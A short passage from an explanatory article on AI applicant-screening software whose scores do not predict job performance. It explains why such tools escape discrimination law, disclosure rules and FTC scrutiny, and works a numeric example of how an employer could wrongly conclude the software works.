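A model whose scores don't predict job performance is the hardest to catch. If it treats every group alike, discrimination law doesn't require the employer to justify it. Colorado makes vendors disclose "known limitations," but a vendor that has never compared its scores with job performance may not know of any. The FTC could sue a vendor for deceptive advertising if its claims went beyond what it had tested, but the agency would first need a reason to investigate.

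The employer may not notice either. Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well. If the scores are meaningless, the 50 applications that recruiters read will include about 10 of those people, compared with 30 under the working model described earlier. If interviewers recognize those 10, the employer will fill all 10 of its jobs with capable people and conclude that the software works.
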